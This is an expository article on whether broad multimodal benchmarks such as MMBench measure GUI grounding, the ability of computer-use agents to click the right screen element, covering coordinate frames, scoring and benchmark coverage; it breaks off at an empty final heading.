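# How Well Multimodal Model Benchmarks Measure the Use of Graphical Interfaces

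## What GUI grounding is and how it differs from answering questions about images

A multimodal language model is a large language model that takes images as well as text as input. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or a scanned form, ask a question about it and get an answer in words. Developers compare these models on broad benchmarks, which are large sets of questions about many kinds of images. A well-known example is MMBench, which uses multiple-choice questions.

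The same models now operate computers. Most software works through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, icons, menus and text fields that people use with a mouse, a keyboard or a fingertip. A GUI agent is a program that connects a model to these controls and gives the model a request, such as finding a flight. Some agents feed the model the structured text behind a page, such as its HTML. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of this text is irrelevant to the task, that styling details clutter it, and that on some platforms it is incomplete or missing. Many agents therefore work from screenshots.

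An agent of this kind has to locate screen elements from instructions. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) called this ability "GUI grounding" and wrote that the multimodal models of the time lacked it.

### One step of an agent

Google's developer guide to its Computer Use tool gives the example of a request to find a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. The application around the model takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it with the request. The model returns one action, a click at x = 450, y = 120, with the stated intent "Click the search box to type the destination." These coordinates are on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, so the application converts them to pixel (648, 108) in the guide's 1440-by-900-pixel browser window. The application clicks there, waits for the page to load, and sends the model a new screenshot for the next step. The cycle repeats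 until the task is finished or something stops it.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of whole computer tasks, describes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as the instruction and a screenshot, and produces an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, such as click(300, 540). The action takes the computer from state *s<sub>t</sub>* to state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*, and the agent receives a new observation. The term "partially observable" fits because a screenshot doesn't show the contents of a closed menu or whether a file was saved to disk.

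A bad click can spoil several steps. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, a model may return a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The text goes into whatever the click selected. The application stops the batch if an action fails, but a click on the wrong spot doesn't count as a failure, so the mistake may show up only in the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of computer use, because forms stay empty and workflows fail when clicks miss.

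### Understanding, grounding and planning on one screen

Suppose a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen shows a notification settings page that lists a dozen apps, each with an on/off switch. An unlabeled gear icon in the upper right corner, 24 pixels square, opens further options, including quiet hours. The user wants no notifications after ten at night.

*GUI understanding* is answering questions about what a screen shows or does, without having to locate anything precisely. A model might be asked which apps on this page have notifications on, or what the gear probably does, with four answers to choose from. *GUI grounding* is finding the place on the screenshot that an instruction refers to, usually by giving the coordinates of a click. If the instruction is to click the gear, a correct answer is a point on the gear, such as its centre at x = 1824, y = 54. Planning is deciding what to do next, and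 the part of an agent that does this is the *planner*. Nothing on the page mentions quiet hours, so the planner has to work out that the gear is worth trying.

The three abilities overlap more than these definitions suggest. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a test made up entirely of interface tasks, has two kinds of grounding instruction for each element. A "basic" instruction describes how the element looks and roughly where it is. An "advanced" one gives only its purpose, such as "Search some latest posts" for a magnifying-glass icon. An instruction to open the advanced options on the settings page would be of this second kind, and a model that can point accurately could still fail it if it didn't know what gears mean on screens. Grounding often requires some understanding of the interface, whereas answering a multiple-choice question about a screen never requires pointing.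 This gives some reason to expect that models that do well on questions will also click well, though they may not.

Planning is easier to separate from grounding. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an action that has already been specified and checks only whether it can find the right place on the screen. Developers can also separate the two when they build an agent. As Wang and colleagues describe, some agents pair a general model that plans with a second model trained specially to locate elements, while others use one model trained to do both. In the paired design, the planner can write "click the gear in the upper right corner" and the second model supplies the coordinates. A general model with poor grounding may still be useful as the planner in such a pair, though it would keep missing its targets if it worked alone.

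### The grounding task and how researchers score it

Cheng and colleagues write grounding as a conditional probability, *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*): the probability that the model assigns to a location *y*, given a screenshot *s* and a text description *x* of the element. The notation of Wang and colleagues makes the contrast with question answering plainer. Their understanding task is

*o*\* = Agent(*V*, *q*, *O*),

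where *V* is the screenshot, *q* a question and *O* a list of possible answers, from which the model selects *o*\*. Their grounding task is

*p* = Agent(*ins*, *V*),

where *ins* is the instruction and *p* a point (*x*, *y*). They drew on the same collection of screenshots for both. What changes is the output: in one task the right answer is already in the input and the model has to recognise it, and in the other the model has to produce two numbers that nobody has supplied.

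To score the answers, annotators draw a rectangle around each target. If the rectangle runs from (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) to (*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>), a predicted click (*x*, *y*) is correct when *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x* ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *y* ≤ *y*<sub>2</sub>. *Point-in-box accuracy* is the share of predicted clicks that are correct. Cheng and colleagues used it for ScreenSpot, their test of locating elements on phone, desktop and web screens. More recently, *PixelOne* (2026) applied it to 4,635 targets from four grounding tests.

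A click one pixel outside the gear's box counts as a miss, just like a click in the opposite corner of the screen. This rule is harsh, but it resembles how software handles clicks. A sample program in OpenAI's computer-use guide uses nearly the same check, refusing any click outside the box of one permitted control. Some tasks, such as selecting a passage of text, involve marking a region instead of a point. For these, Sacco and colleagues require a box that covers at least 90% of the target, with at least 70% precision.

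### Coordinate frames and resizing

The *coordinate frame* is the scale a model uses to state a position, and a point can't be interpreted without knowing it. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built around a bomb-defusal game, supports the three common frames: actual pixels, whole numbers from 0 to 1000 on each axis, and fractions from 0 to 1. All three put the origin at the top left corner, with *y* increasing downwards.

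Pixel coordinates may not refer to screen pixels, because the image that reaches the model is often smaller than the screen. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude returns pixel positions in the resized image. For models on the company's standard resolution tier, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456 by 819, and the application has to scale the coordinates back up. The centre of the gear therefore has four correct descriptions, and three of them will misplace the click if the application treats them as screen pixels.

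| Coordinate frame | Centre of the gear | Where the click lands if read as screen pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Screen pixels (1920 × 1080) | (1824, 54) | On the gear |
| Pixels of the resized image (1456 × 819) | (1383, 41) | 441 pixels too far left |
| 0–1000 grid | (950, 50) | 874 pixels too far left |
| 0–1 fractions | (0.95, 0.05) | In the top left corner of the screen |

Coordinates on the 0–1000 grid and coordinates written as fractions stay the same when the whole image is resized, but rounding makes them less precise. One unit on the 0–1000 grid covers about two pixels of this screen horizontally and one vertically, which hardly matters. Fractions with two decimals, as in Cheng and colleagues' example answer "click (0.49, 0.40)", have steps of about 19 pixels horizontally and 11 vertically. Rounding alone can then shift a click almost 10 pixels sideways, on an icon that extends only 12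 pixels either side of its centre.

Coordinate conventions differ between model families and between versions within a family. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) announces a move from the pixels used by Qwen2.5-VL to the 0–1000 grid. *LookAnything* (2026), which compares models on finding what people in a picture are looking at, swaps the two axes for Google's Gemini models before scoring because they put *y* before *x*. Models also don't always use the coordinate frame they are asked for. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), Gemini 4 gave 94 whole-image answers when asked for pixels. Of these, 14 contained values above 1000, which can only be pixels, but most of the others were on the 0–1000 grid.

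### Small targets and lucky guesses

The gear covers 24 × 24 = 576 of the screen's 2,073,600 pixels. That is about 0.03% of the area, or one part in 3,600. A click at a random spot will therefore almost never hit it, while a random guess on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time. On a thousand questions the guesser collects about 250 correct answers; on a thousand such icons, most likely none. (A real model's wild guesses are not uniform, since it may favour corners and toolbars, and many targets are larger than this one. The gap remains enormous.)

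The same percentage therefore means different things on the two kinds of test. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% on average on four-option questions, whereas luck would contribute almost nothing to a 50% score on icons of this size. Wang and colleagues try to adjust for the number of options, *m*, by multiplying each correct answer by (*m* − 1)/*m*, so a correct answer among four counts as 0.75. This lowers the average score from guessing to about 0.19, but it also lowers the maximum to 0.75, and guessing still earns a quarter of it.

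Shrinking the image makes the icon harder to find but doesn't lower the odds of hitting it by chance. Cheng and colleagues built their model on one that took images of 448 by 448 pixels. At that size, the gear is about 6 pixels wide and 10 high. It still fills one part in 3,600 of the image, but its teeth have probably blurred together, while the page's main heading may well remain readable. Answering a question about the heading therefore takes much less visual detail than clicking the gear. Newer models accept larger images. At the 1456 by 819 size, the gear is about 18 pixels wide and high, and Anthropic also offers a zoom action that lets the model inspect part of the screen at full resolution. However, Sacco and colleagues include targets far smaller than an icon, such as the dividers between spreadsheet columns, which are one to three pixels thick.

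Point-in-box accuracy scores every missed click as zero, whatever the cause. Anthropic gives developers a short list for diagnosing these misses. Clicks that are always off in the same direction usually mean that the application has mixed up coordinate frames. A click that lands in the right area but just misses suggests that the target is tiny or that detail was lost when the image was shrunk. A click on the wrong element altogether suggests an ambiguous instruction or a similar-looking element nearby.

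### Ways of avoiding coordinates

Some agents can find their targets from text instead of by sight. They use an *accessibility tree*, a structured text description of the elements on a screen, which the browser or operating system supplies for screen readers and similar aids. The tree gives a name, description, role and state for each element, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers. The version that Xie and colleagues gave to models also included positions and sizes, so a model could take the coordinates from the text. But some programs support the tree poorly, and the raw tree can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

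*Set-of-Mark* is a method that draws labels, usually numbers, on parts of an image so that the model can name a label instead of giving coordinates. Software then turns the chosen label into a position, which in *GPTNT* is the centre of the element. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method because GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time, could hardly produce accurate coordinates even for a dog in a photograph.

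Agents can also partly bypass the mouse by writing code. OpenAI recommends this for its GPT-6 Astra model, although the scripts may still contain clicks at screenshot coordinates. OpenAI also offers separate tools that read a web page's text and act on named controls.

With an accessibility tree or Set-of-Mark, a model chooses an element from a list instead of locating it on the screen, which makes the task more like a multiple-choice question. An agent that succeeds with these aids may be doing little grounding. Where they are missing or incomplete, the model has only the screenshot and must work out where to click. Broad benchmarks such as MMBench also test the ability to choose from a list, so a high score on them may not show that a model can click in the right place.

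## What broad benchmarks contain

A broad benchmark covers GUI grounding only if some of its images show software and some of its answers are positions on those images. If such questions make up a tiny share of the total, the skill has little effect on the overall score. The papers that introduce these benchmarks describe their tasks, answer formats and image sources, which is enough to check most of this. MMBench has no interface category, and none of its answers are clicks. A few later benchmarks include screenshots of software, but of these only MEGA-Bench scores any answers by their position on a screen, and it does so in four of its 505 tasks.

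### How MMBench works

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is meant to show where a model is strong and where it is weak. Version 1.1, released in April 2024, has 3,217 questions, each with an image and two to four options, one of which is right. The questions test 20 abilities, with at least 125 questions for each. Among the six groups below, "logic reasoning" is a loose name for reading charts and guessing what happens next.

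| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Coarse perception | Image style, scene, emotion, quality, topic |
| Fine-grained perception, one object | Object localization, attribute recognition, celebrity recognition, text recognition (OCR) |
| Fine-grained perception, several objects | Spatial relationship, attribute comparison, action recognition |
| Attribute reasoning | Physical properties, function, a person's identity or occupation |
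| Relation reasoning | Social, physical and natural relations |
| Logic reasoning | Structured image-text understanding, future prediction |

None of the 20 abilities concerns software. Recognising celebrities has its own category, although an agent filling in forms hardly ever needs to do it. This category also lowers some models' scores. GPT-4V refused to answer in 1.8% of cases, and 74% of the questions it refused were about celebrities.

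For each ability, the team compiled 10 to 20 example questions, and student volunteers then collected more of the same kind. An interface question could therefore enter the set only as an example of something else, such as text recognition. Liu and colleagues also had a person check any question that most of a group of language models could answer without the image, or that no multimodal model could answer, and remove it if it was faulty. This filtering improves the quality of the questions but doesn't widen the range of subjects.

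A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing, and some models also tend to choose a particular letter. Liu and colleagues address this with *CircularEval*, which puts a question with *N* options to the model up to *N* times, shifting the options by one place each time. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. In one of their examples, the model has to count the apples in a picture and choose between 4, 3, 2 and 1. It answers correctly in only three of the four arrangements, so it fails the question.

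A model that guesses at random each time passes with probability (1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This is 1/4 for two options, 1/27 for three, and 1/256 for four. With four options, the chance of passing by guessing is therefore about 0.4%, compared with 25% for a single guess. Under this rule, OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, dropped from 36.7% to 2.6% on the development set, while GPT-4V dropped from about 85% to 74.3%. A version of GPT-4 that received only the text scored 2.9% on the test set.

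CircularEval thus removes most of the benefit of guessing, but the model still only has to recognise the right answer among the options.

MMBench also accepts answers that don't follow the expected format. Some models reply in a sentence instead of a letter. If simple matching finds no letter or option in the reply, GPT-4 picks the option closest in meaning. On a sample of about 420 such replies, its choice matched that of human volunteers 91.5% of the time. For Qwen-VL-Plus, this step raised accuracy on single attempts by 15 points. The step is reasonable for testing what a model has understood, but no similar step interprets an agent's clicks.

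### The abilities closest to interface work

Several of the 20 abilities would help a model use a graphical interface. The notification settings page, with its small gear icon, shows roughly how much each would help.

Text recognition covers text, formulas and sheets. The sample questions are about the meaning of an outdoor billboard and the intended message of a picture. A model that reads well could identify the heading of the settings page and the names of the apps, but the gear icon has no label, and a model can read a word without being able to say where it is on the screen.

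*Structured image-text understanding* comes closer. Its definition mentions charts and code, and Liu and colleagues also mention tables, diagrams and layouts in discussing the results. A settings page is a layout too, with labels that belong to switches and headings that apply to groups of controls. The sample questions are about charts, asking which hobby the fewest people like and which fruit the most kids like, but they could still tell us something about GUI understanding. Every multimodal model in the main results scored lower on logic reasoning, the group that contains this ability, than on MMBench as a whole. Qwen-VL-Max, for instance, scored 54.9% on logic reasoning and 75.4% overall. The group also includes predicting the future, so the gap isn't due to charts and layouts alone, but it does show that a model can score well overall and still be weak on the most interface-like part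 of the test.

Function reasoning resembles working out what an icon does, but the objects in its definition are a broom, a spatula and a pen. A question about the purpose of a gear icon would fit the same format, though knowing what a spatula is for wouldn't help much in answering it.

The most promising name on the list is *object localization*. Its definition includes an object's position, "its absolute coordinates in the image", the number of objects and their orientation. The sample questions, though, are about how many apples and bananas a picture contains and which corner the juice is in, with up, down, left and right as the options. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, "right" would place the gear only within half the screen, an area 1,800 times the size of the icon.

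A question about absolute coordinates would still offer at most four options. If these were far apart, a model could choose between them with only a rough idea of the position, whereas a click on the gear has to be accurate to about 12 pixels in each direction.

### Where MMBench gets its images

Liu and colleagues list the source of every image:

| Source | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2,590 | 80.5% |
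| COCO | 179 | 5.6% |
| ScienceQA | 156 | 4.8% |
| ARAS | 76 | 2.4% |
| Places | 59 | 1.8% |
| KonIQ-10k | 32 | 1.0% |
| ShapeWorld | 20 | 0.6% |
| W3C School | 20 | 0.6% |
| LLaVA | 19 | 0.6% |
| VSR | 19 | 0.6% |
| TextVQA | 18 | 0.6% |
| PISC | 15 | 0.5% |
| CLEVR | 14 | 0.4% |

The named datasets consist mainly of photographs, school science questions and computer-generated shapes, and none is a collection of interface screenshots. The 20 images from W3C School, a site for learning web programming, may well show code, which would suit the ability that includes reading code. Even if all 20 showed a browser window, they would account for only 0.6% of the questions.

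The internet images are the main uncertainty, because the table doesn't describe them further. A few of the 2,590 pictures could easily be screenshots. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used to translate questions into Chinese includes an example that asks which text goes with an image posted on Twitter, but the question is about the picture in the post, and answering it doesn't involve operating an app or website.

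Someone could count the benchmark's images of screens in an afternoon, and see what the questions about them ask, because all the images and questions are public. The answers are public only for the development set, which contains nearly 1,300 questions, or about 40% of the total. Models' performance on questions about screens could be compared within that set. None of the benchmark's questions require a model to click, since every question has a list of options.

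The data for such a count is easy to get. *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers*, from AIMS, a site at Stanford, combines the original images with the answers of 251 test subjects to 12,175 items. There are nearly four times as many items as questions, probably because each arrangement of the options counts separately. AIMS also marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them well. Small differences between leading models on MMBench therefore mean little now, even for the abilities it covers.

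### Other benchmarks of the same kind

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 14 subtasks. Ten test perception, such as whether an object is present, how many there are, what colour it is, and which film a poster advertises. The other four test commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The subtasks closest to interface work are text recognition, code reasoning and position, but they ask only for yes-or-no answers, so the model never has to click anything.

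Even on such simple questions, a model can detect objects well but locate them poorly. GPT-4V scored 190 out of 200 on whether an object exists and only 95 on where it is.

SEED-Bench, MM-Vet, MMMU and MMStar are four other tests that developers often report. Two papers that introduced larger benchmarks, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *MEGA-Bench*, and Ying, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *MMT-Bench*, compare their formats:

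- SEED-Bench has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions on images and video, in 12 tasks.
- MMMU has about 11,500 questions at the level of college exams, covering 30 subjects. Most are multiple choice, and some are open.
- MMStar takes its multiple-choice questions from existing material, so it inherits the gaps of its sources.
- MM-Vet has only about 200 questions. The two papers disagree about its format: Ying and colleagues list it as multiple choice, Chen and colleagues as free-form. *VLMEvalKit* (2024), which describes a toolkit for running such tests, puts it under "subjective evaluation", which fits free-form answers better.

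None of the four organises its tasks around interfaces or scores answers by their position on a screen. It is harder to rule out that they include a few screenshots, because the comparisons describe the image sources only in words like "existing" and "diverse". Ying and colleagues also complain that MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench test text recognition mostly on images with little text. This matters for interfaces because a spreadsheet or an email inbox can have hundreds of words on one screen.

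SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a later test in the SEED-Bench family, partly fills this gap. It covers text-rich images in three categories (charts, maps and web pages), so it does include screens. Its questions are again multiple choice, and they test GUI understanding but not grounding.

### Two benchmarks with interface tasks

MMT-Bench was meant to cover as many kinds of visual task as possible. It has 31,325 multiple-choice questions in 162 subtasks, four of which are grouped under "GUI navigation": general use, Google apps, installing software and web shopping. Each of the four has 200 questions about screenshots, for a total of 800, or 2.6% of the benchmark. Ying and colleagues list visual localization among the abilities these questions require, so the questions may well involve finding things on a screen. However, the model still answers by choosing from a list of at most eight options.

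A share of 2.6% is too small to affect the total score much. If two models did equally well on everything else, but one got every GUI question right and the other got them all wrong, their overall scores would differ by only about two and a half points.

For MEGA-Bench, Chen and colleagues had sixteen annotators put together 505 tasks with 8,186 samples, and encouraged them to avoid multiple choice where another format was more natural. Interface screenshots appear in 93 tasks with 1,517 samples, or about 18% of the benchmark. Thirteen of these tasks concern the layout of particular apps, including YouTube, Excel, Zoom and the iPhone's settings. Another 18 come under "GUI operation", which Chen and colleagues class as planning.

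Four of the benchmark's 505 tasks (0.8%) are based on GUI-Act, a dataset of actions on interfaces, and score the model on the coordinates it gives. The benchmark's scoring rules include a point-in-box check, but only one task uses it. At the average of 16 samples per task, the four tasks would have around 65 clicks or boxes, which is enough to notice that a model can't point at all, but not to rank good models reliably.

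The evaluation software also makes small targets harder to identify, because it shrinks any image whose longer side exceeds 1,000 pixels before sending it to the model. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot becomes 1000 by 563, which reduces the 24-pixel gear to 12.5 pixels wide. A model that can make out small details in large images can't use that ability here.

Chen and colleagues report a separate score for interface screenshots, which is more useful than the total. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini on the whole benchmark (43.8 against 43.1) but much lower on interface screenshots (38.7 against 47.2). The overall scores would have misled someone choosing between the two for work on screens. But the interface score mostly measures understanding. If it is a plain average over the 93 tasks, failing all four coordinate tasks would lower it by no more than about four points. GPT-4o,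 which had the top score of 60.8, could in principle have scored nearly as high without being able to click on anything.

| Benchmark | Size | Interface screens | Answers given as positions on a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | 3,217 questions | No category; a few possible among 2,590 internet images | None |
| MME | 14 subtasks | No subtask | None (yes or no) |
| SEED-Bench | About 19,000 questions | No task; stray images possible | None |
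| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | About 2,300 questions | Web pages, one of three categories | None |
| MM-Vet | About 200 questions | No category; stray images possible | None |
| MMMU | About 11,500 questions | No subject; stray images possible | None |
| MMStar | 18 tasks | No task; stray images possible | None |
| MMT-Bench | 31,325 questions | 800 questions (2.6%) | None (multiple choice) |
| MEGA-Bench | 505 tasks | 93 tasks (18%) | 4 tasks (0.8%) |

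### Averages and toolkits

Developers rarely rely on a single benchmark. Qwen2-VL's developers, for example, evaluated it on 27 image and video tests, according to Chen and colleagues. Readers can't easily keep 27 numbers in mind, so leaderboards average some of them.

OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation project, runs an Open VLM Leaderboard of this kind. The average that developers commonly quoted from it in 2024 and 2025 combines eight tests: MMBench, MMStar, MMMU, MM-Vet, MathVista (mathematics), AI2D (diagrams), OCRBench (reading text) and HallusionBench (illusions and hallucinations). None of the eight is a GUI test. Averaging them makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one benchmark, but the average can't reflect a skill that none of them tests.

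Adding a GUI test to such an average would be of limited help, because high scores on the other tests can offset a low score on that one. Suppose the average had nine equal parts, one of them a test of GUI grounding. A model that scored 80% on the eight old tests and 35% on grounding would average 75%. A model that scored 75% on all nine would have the same average, but it would be a far better choice for an agent that has to click. Readers of any general index can check its list of components to see whether it includes interface tasks, but they need the separate score to see how a model did on them.

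The toolkits that run these tests have changed more than the averages. Liu and colleagues ran MMBench with the software described in *VLMEvalKit*, which once supported more than 80 benchmarks, on subjects from exam questions to driving scenes and aesthetics. It now supports more than 330, including tests of GUI grounding. A developer can therefore run MMBench and a grounding test with the same software and report both, but the two results remain separate. MMBench-GUI is also a separate benchmark, despite its name, and doesn't count towards a model's MMBench score.

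### Coverage and prediction

A benchmark's score may predict abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. Pupils with good marks in maths, for example, often do well in history too. Something similar could be true of multimodal models, because reading small text and recognising symbols help on both MMBench and a settings page, and a developer who trains a model well for one purpose may have trained it well for others. Finding out whether models with higher MMBench scores also click more accurately requires data on both, since the test questions alone can't show it.

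MMT-Bench offers initial evidence because the same models answered both its GUI questions and its other questions. Ying and colleagues trained a separate copy of one model, QwenVL-Chat, on each of the 162 subtasks, then grouped the subtasks that changed the model's weights in similar ways. The four GUI subtasks formed their own cluster, so the model apparently learned something different from them than from the rest of the benchmark.

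Ying and colleagues also compared how models ranked on each cluster with how they ranked on the whole benchmark. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.73 for the largest cluster, which consists mostly of recognition tasks, but only 0.12 for the GUI cluster. A model's overall rank was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank on the GUI questions.

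This contrast should be interpreted cautiously. The largest cluster contains 53 of the 162 subtasks, so it is partly being compared with itself. The models also averaged only 31.4% accuracy on the GUI questions. If many of their answers were guesses, their ranking would depend partly on luck, and a low correlation would be expected. The models date from early 2024 or before, and because they chose answers from a list, the result doesn't show how well overall scores predict clicking accuracy.

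## Why interface tasks were left out

Researchers had large collections of app screens years before MMBench appeared in July 2023, and at least one collection included a test of pointing to the right element. The early broad benchmarks made little use of them. Some of their developers have written that they wanted to measure general abilities and that practical applications of the models were still limited. Other possible reasons include low-resolution images, awkward answer formats and agents that could work without clicking. These reasons fit the period well but are mostly inferred from what models could do at the time.

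### Interface datasets before 2023

The best-known collection of app screens came from research on app design. For *Rico*, Deka, Huang and colleagues (2017) used crowd workers and automation to gather more than 72,000 screens from over 9,700 Android apps. They presented the dataset at a conference on user interface software, and the five uses they proposed for it included searching for similar designs and generating layouts, but not testing models that answer questions about images.

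Wichers, Hakkani-Tür and Chen wanted people to be able to operate a computer by voice. For their 2018 paper, *Resolving Referring Expressions in Images With Labeled Elements*, crowd workers looked at a web page with one element highlighted and typed a request that referred to it, such as "click the login button". This produced about 104,000 pairs of images and requests. The researchers' model gave every pixel a probability of belonging to the target, and the researchers counted how often the most probable pixel was on the right element. The best version of the model was right 42% of the time. The paper used this measure, which is nearly the same as point-in-box accuracy, almost five years before MMBench.

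*Widget Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) addressed accessibility. A screen reader can announce a button to a blind user only if the developer has given it a text label, and many developers don't. The team paid more than 5,000 crowd workers to describe unlabeled elements and collected 162,859 short descriptions of 61,285 elements, the most common being "go back". A model's task was to write descriptions like these.

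*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers evaluate multimodal models, lists these two datasets along with Screen2Words and ScreenQA. It calls the web page dataset RefExp.

| Dataset | Date | What a model has to do | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rico | October 2017 | No single task | App design |
| RefExp | October 2018 | Find the element on a web page that a phrase refers to | Voice control and dialogue systems |
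| Widget Captioning | October 2020 | Describe an element in words | Accessibility |
| Screen2Words | 2021 | Summarise a phone screen | Human-computer interaction |
| ScreenQA | 2022 | Answer questions about a phone screen | Screen understanding |

Interface researchers used this material heavily. Deka, Huang and Nichols (2021), in *An Early Rico Retrospective*, counted nearly 100 citations of the original paper, and *WebUI* (2023) describes Rico as the primary data source for much of the work on understanding interfaces. The retrospective appeared in a book on AI for human-computer interaction, a field with its own conferences and reasons for studying screens. The people who built general tests of multimodal models did not adopt the material.

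Interface tasks would not have been difficult to add. About a fifth of MMBench's questions use images from existing public datasets, and Liu and colleagues had a simple method for turning such images into multiple-choice questions. For a photograph from COCO, the correct option is a description of the image and the wrong options are descriptions that don't match it. The same method would work for an app screen and its Screen2Words summary. Grounding data was nearly as easy to obtain. To train SeeClick, Cheng and colleagues reversed Widget Captioning, using each description as an instruction and the element it described as the target.

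The older datasets did have drawbacks. *WebUI* notes that they are expensive to update and that models trained on them may do worse on newer Android designs. They also contain errors. Li and colleagues started with about 78,000 screens, had workers check whether the recorded positions of elements matched the screenshots, and kept 24,571. This would be a serious problem for someone training a model but less so for someone writing a test. MMBench's first version needed only about 75 questions per ability, and annotators could have taken that many new screenshots by hand.

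### Models that answered in sentences

Many models in 2023 couldn't reliably give an answer in the requested form. Liu and colleagues asked eight of them for the letter of an option. Simple matching found a letter in only 1% of the replies from LLaMA-Adapter and about 10% of those from LLaVA, although the rate was at least 98% for two other models. Multiple choice still allowed the models to be compared, because free-text replies could be matched to the options.

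That step can't turn a sentence into click coordinates, so a benchmark that required coordinates might have measured little except which models followed the format. This is a plausible reason to avoid clicks, and models' difficulty with answer formats is well documented. But Liu and colleagues cite that difficulty to explain their scoring method, and its link to interface tasks is an inference.

The two best models in the first MMBench results, Shikra and Kosmos-2, could state the positions of objects. They were the only ones of the 14 models tested to score above 50% on the test set. Both had learned from data on where objects are in images, and Liu and colleagues credited this data for much of their advantage. So the MMBench team knew that models could learn to localize objects, and even recommended training them to do so, but still tested localization with multiple-choice questions.

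Multiple choice also allows questions about interfaces. In *UIBert* (2021), the model receives a phrase and about 20 elements detected on a phone screen, and selects the element the phrase refers to. It chose correctly 91% of the time. A broad benchmark could have included a screenshot with four labeled boxes and a question about which one opens the settings. The limits of the models may explain why broad benchmarks didn't require clicking, but not why they included so few screenshots.

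### Small images and unfamiliar screens

Cheng and colleagues write that grounding received limited attention because of the "constrained capabilities" of earlier vision-language models, and that the research that did exist relied largely on the Android screens collected in 2017. However, they were promoting a new interface test, and they don't specify which capabilities they mean.

Interface tasks may have been left out because models worked with small images. Many models in 2023 shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and Cheng and colleagues still described 448 by 448 as a "higher resolution" in January 2024. Several models in the MMBench results used an image encoder that divides the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A 224-pixel image has 16 such patches along each side, so each patch covers 120 by 67.5 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 screen. The 24-pixel gear icon on the notification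 settings page would fill about 7% of one patch and measure roughly 3 by 5 pixels in the shrunken image, so a model could hardly recognise it, let alone click on it.

Shrinking affects phone screens less, because their icons take up more of the screen. On a phone display 360 units wide and 640 high, a 24-unit icon would still be about 15 by 8 pixels after shrinking, and buttons with text are larger. Since most of the existing datasets consisted of phone screens, a test of modest difficulty was possible even at this resolution.

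Another possible reason is a lack of training data. According to the survey by Fu and colleagues, most open models had not been trained on interface images. Comparing SeeClick with Qwen-VL, the model it was built on, separates the effect of training from that of image size, because both take 448-pixel input. SeeClick's developers trained it on about a million examples, which included web pages, phone screens and some general material. It averaged 53% on ScreenSpot, compared with 5% for the original Qwen-VL. Part of this gain may come from practice with the expected kind of answer, and small icons remained hard. Still, images of this size clearly contained enough detail for many clicks, and Qwen-VL's main limitation was a lack of training on screens.

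Neither problem is a strong reason to leave a task out of a benchmark, because benchmarks often include tasks that models do badly. In the first MMBench results, the models averaged only 17.8% on logic reasoning, which Liu and colleagues called a promising direction for improvement. Fu and colleagues mention unfamiliar data to explain why models scored poorly on interface tests, not why such tests are scarce.

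The lack of interface tasks in benchmarks may also have kept models weak at them. Fu and colleagues observe that developers who optimise for objective tests tend to add many questions of that kind to their training data. If the popular benchmarks contained no screens, developers had less reason to collect them. The models' continued weakness would then have made an interface test look premature. Nobody has documented this loop, but each step is plausible.

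### A separate tradition for photographs

Computer vision researchers already had tests for locating things from a description. The best known are RefCOCO and its relatives, in which the model has to find the part of a photograph that a phrase such as "woman in red" refers to. Developers could report a RefCOCO score alongside an MMBench score, so a broad benchmark had less need for a coordinate test of its own.

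By 2024, multimodal models had caught up with specialised systems on these tests, according to Fu and colleagues. But Cheng and colleagues point out that this work had dealt mainly with natural images, while screenshots are full of text, icons and small controls. The test results could therefore make localization seem closer to solved than it was.

Early results suggested that screens were harder than photographs. Wichers and colleagues trained the same model design separately on photographs and web pages. The version that received only the image and the phrase picked the right place in 74% of cases on the photographs in RefCOCO but in only 27% on web pages. The comparison isn't exact, because the phrases and the amount of training data also differed, but the gap is large. Earlier photograph tests also missed some weaknesses. Fu and colleagues describe a newer test, Ref-L4, with longer phrases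 and more kinds of objects, on which the best open models averaged about 66% and did worse on small targets.

The survey places visual grounding on photographs among the "foundational" capabilities but interface tasks among the "extended applications", next to medical images and autonomous driving. Finding a button is more like finding a woman in red in a photograph than reading an X-ray, so this division probably reflects the history of the fields as much as the nature of the tasks. It is only indirect evidence about MMBench, whose paper doesn't mention RefCOCO as a reason to leave anything out.

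### Agents that didn't have to point

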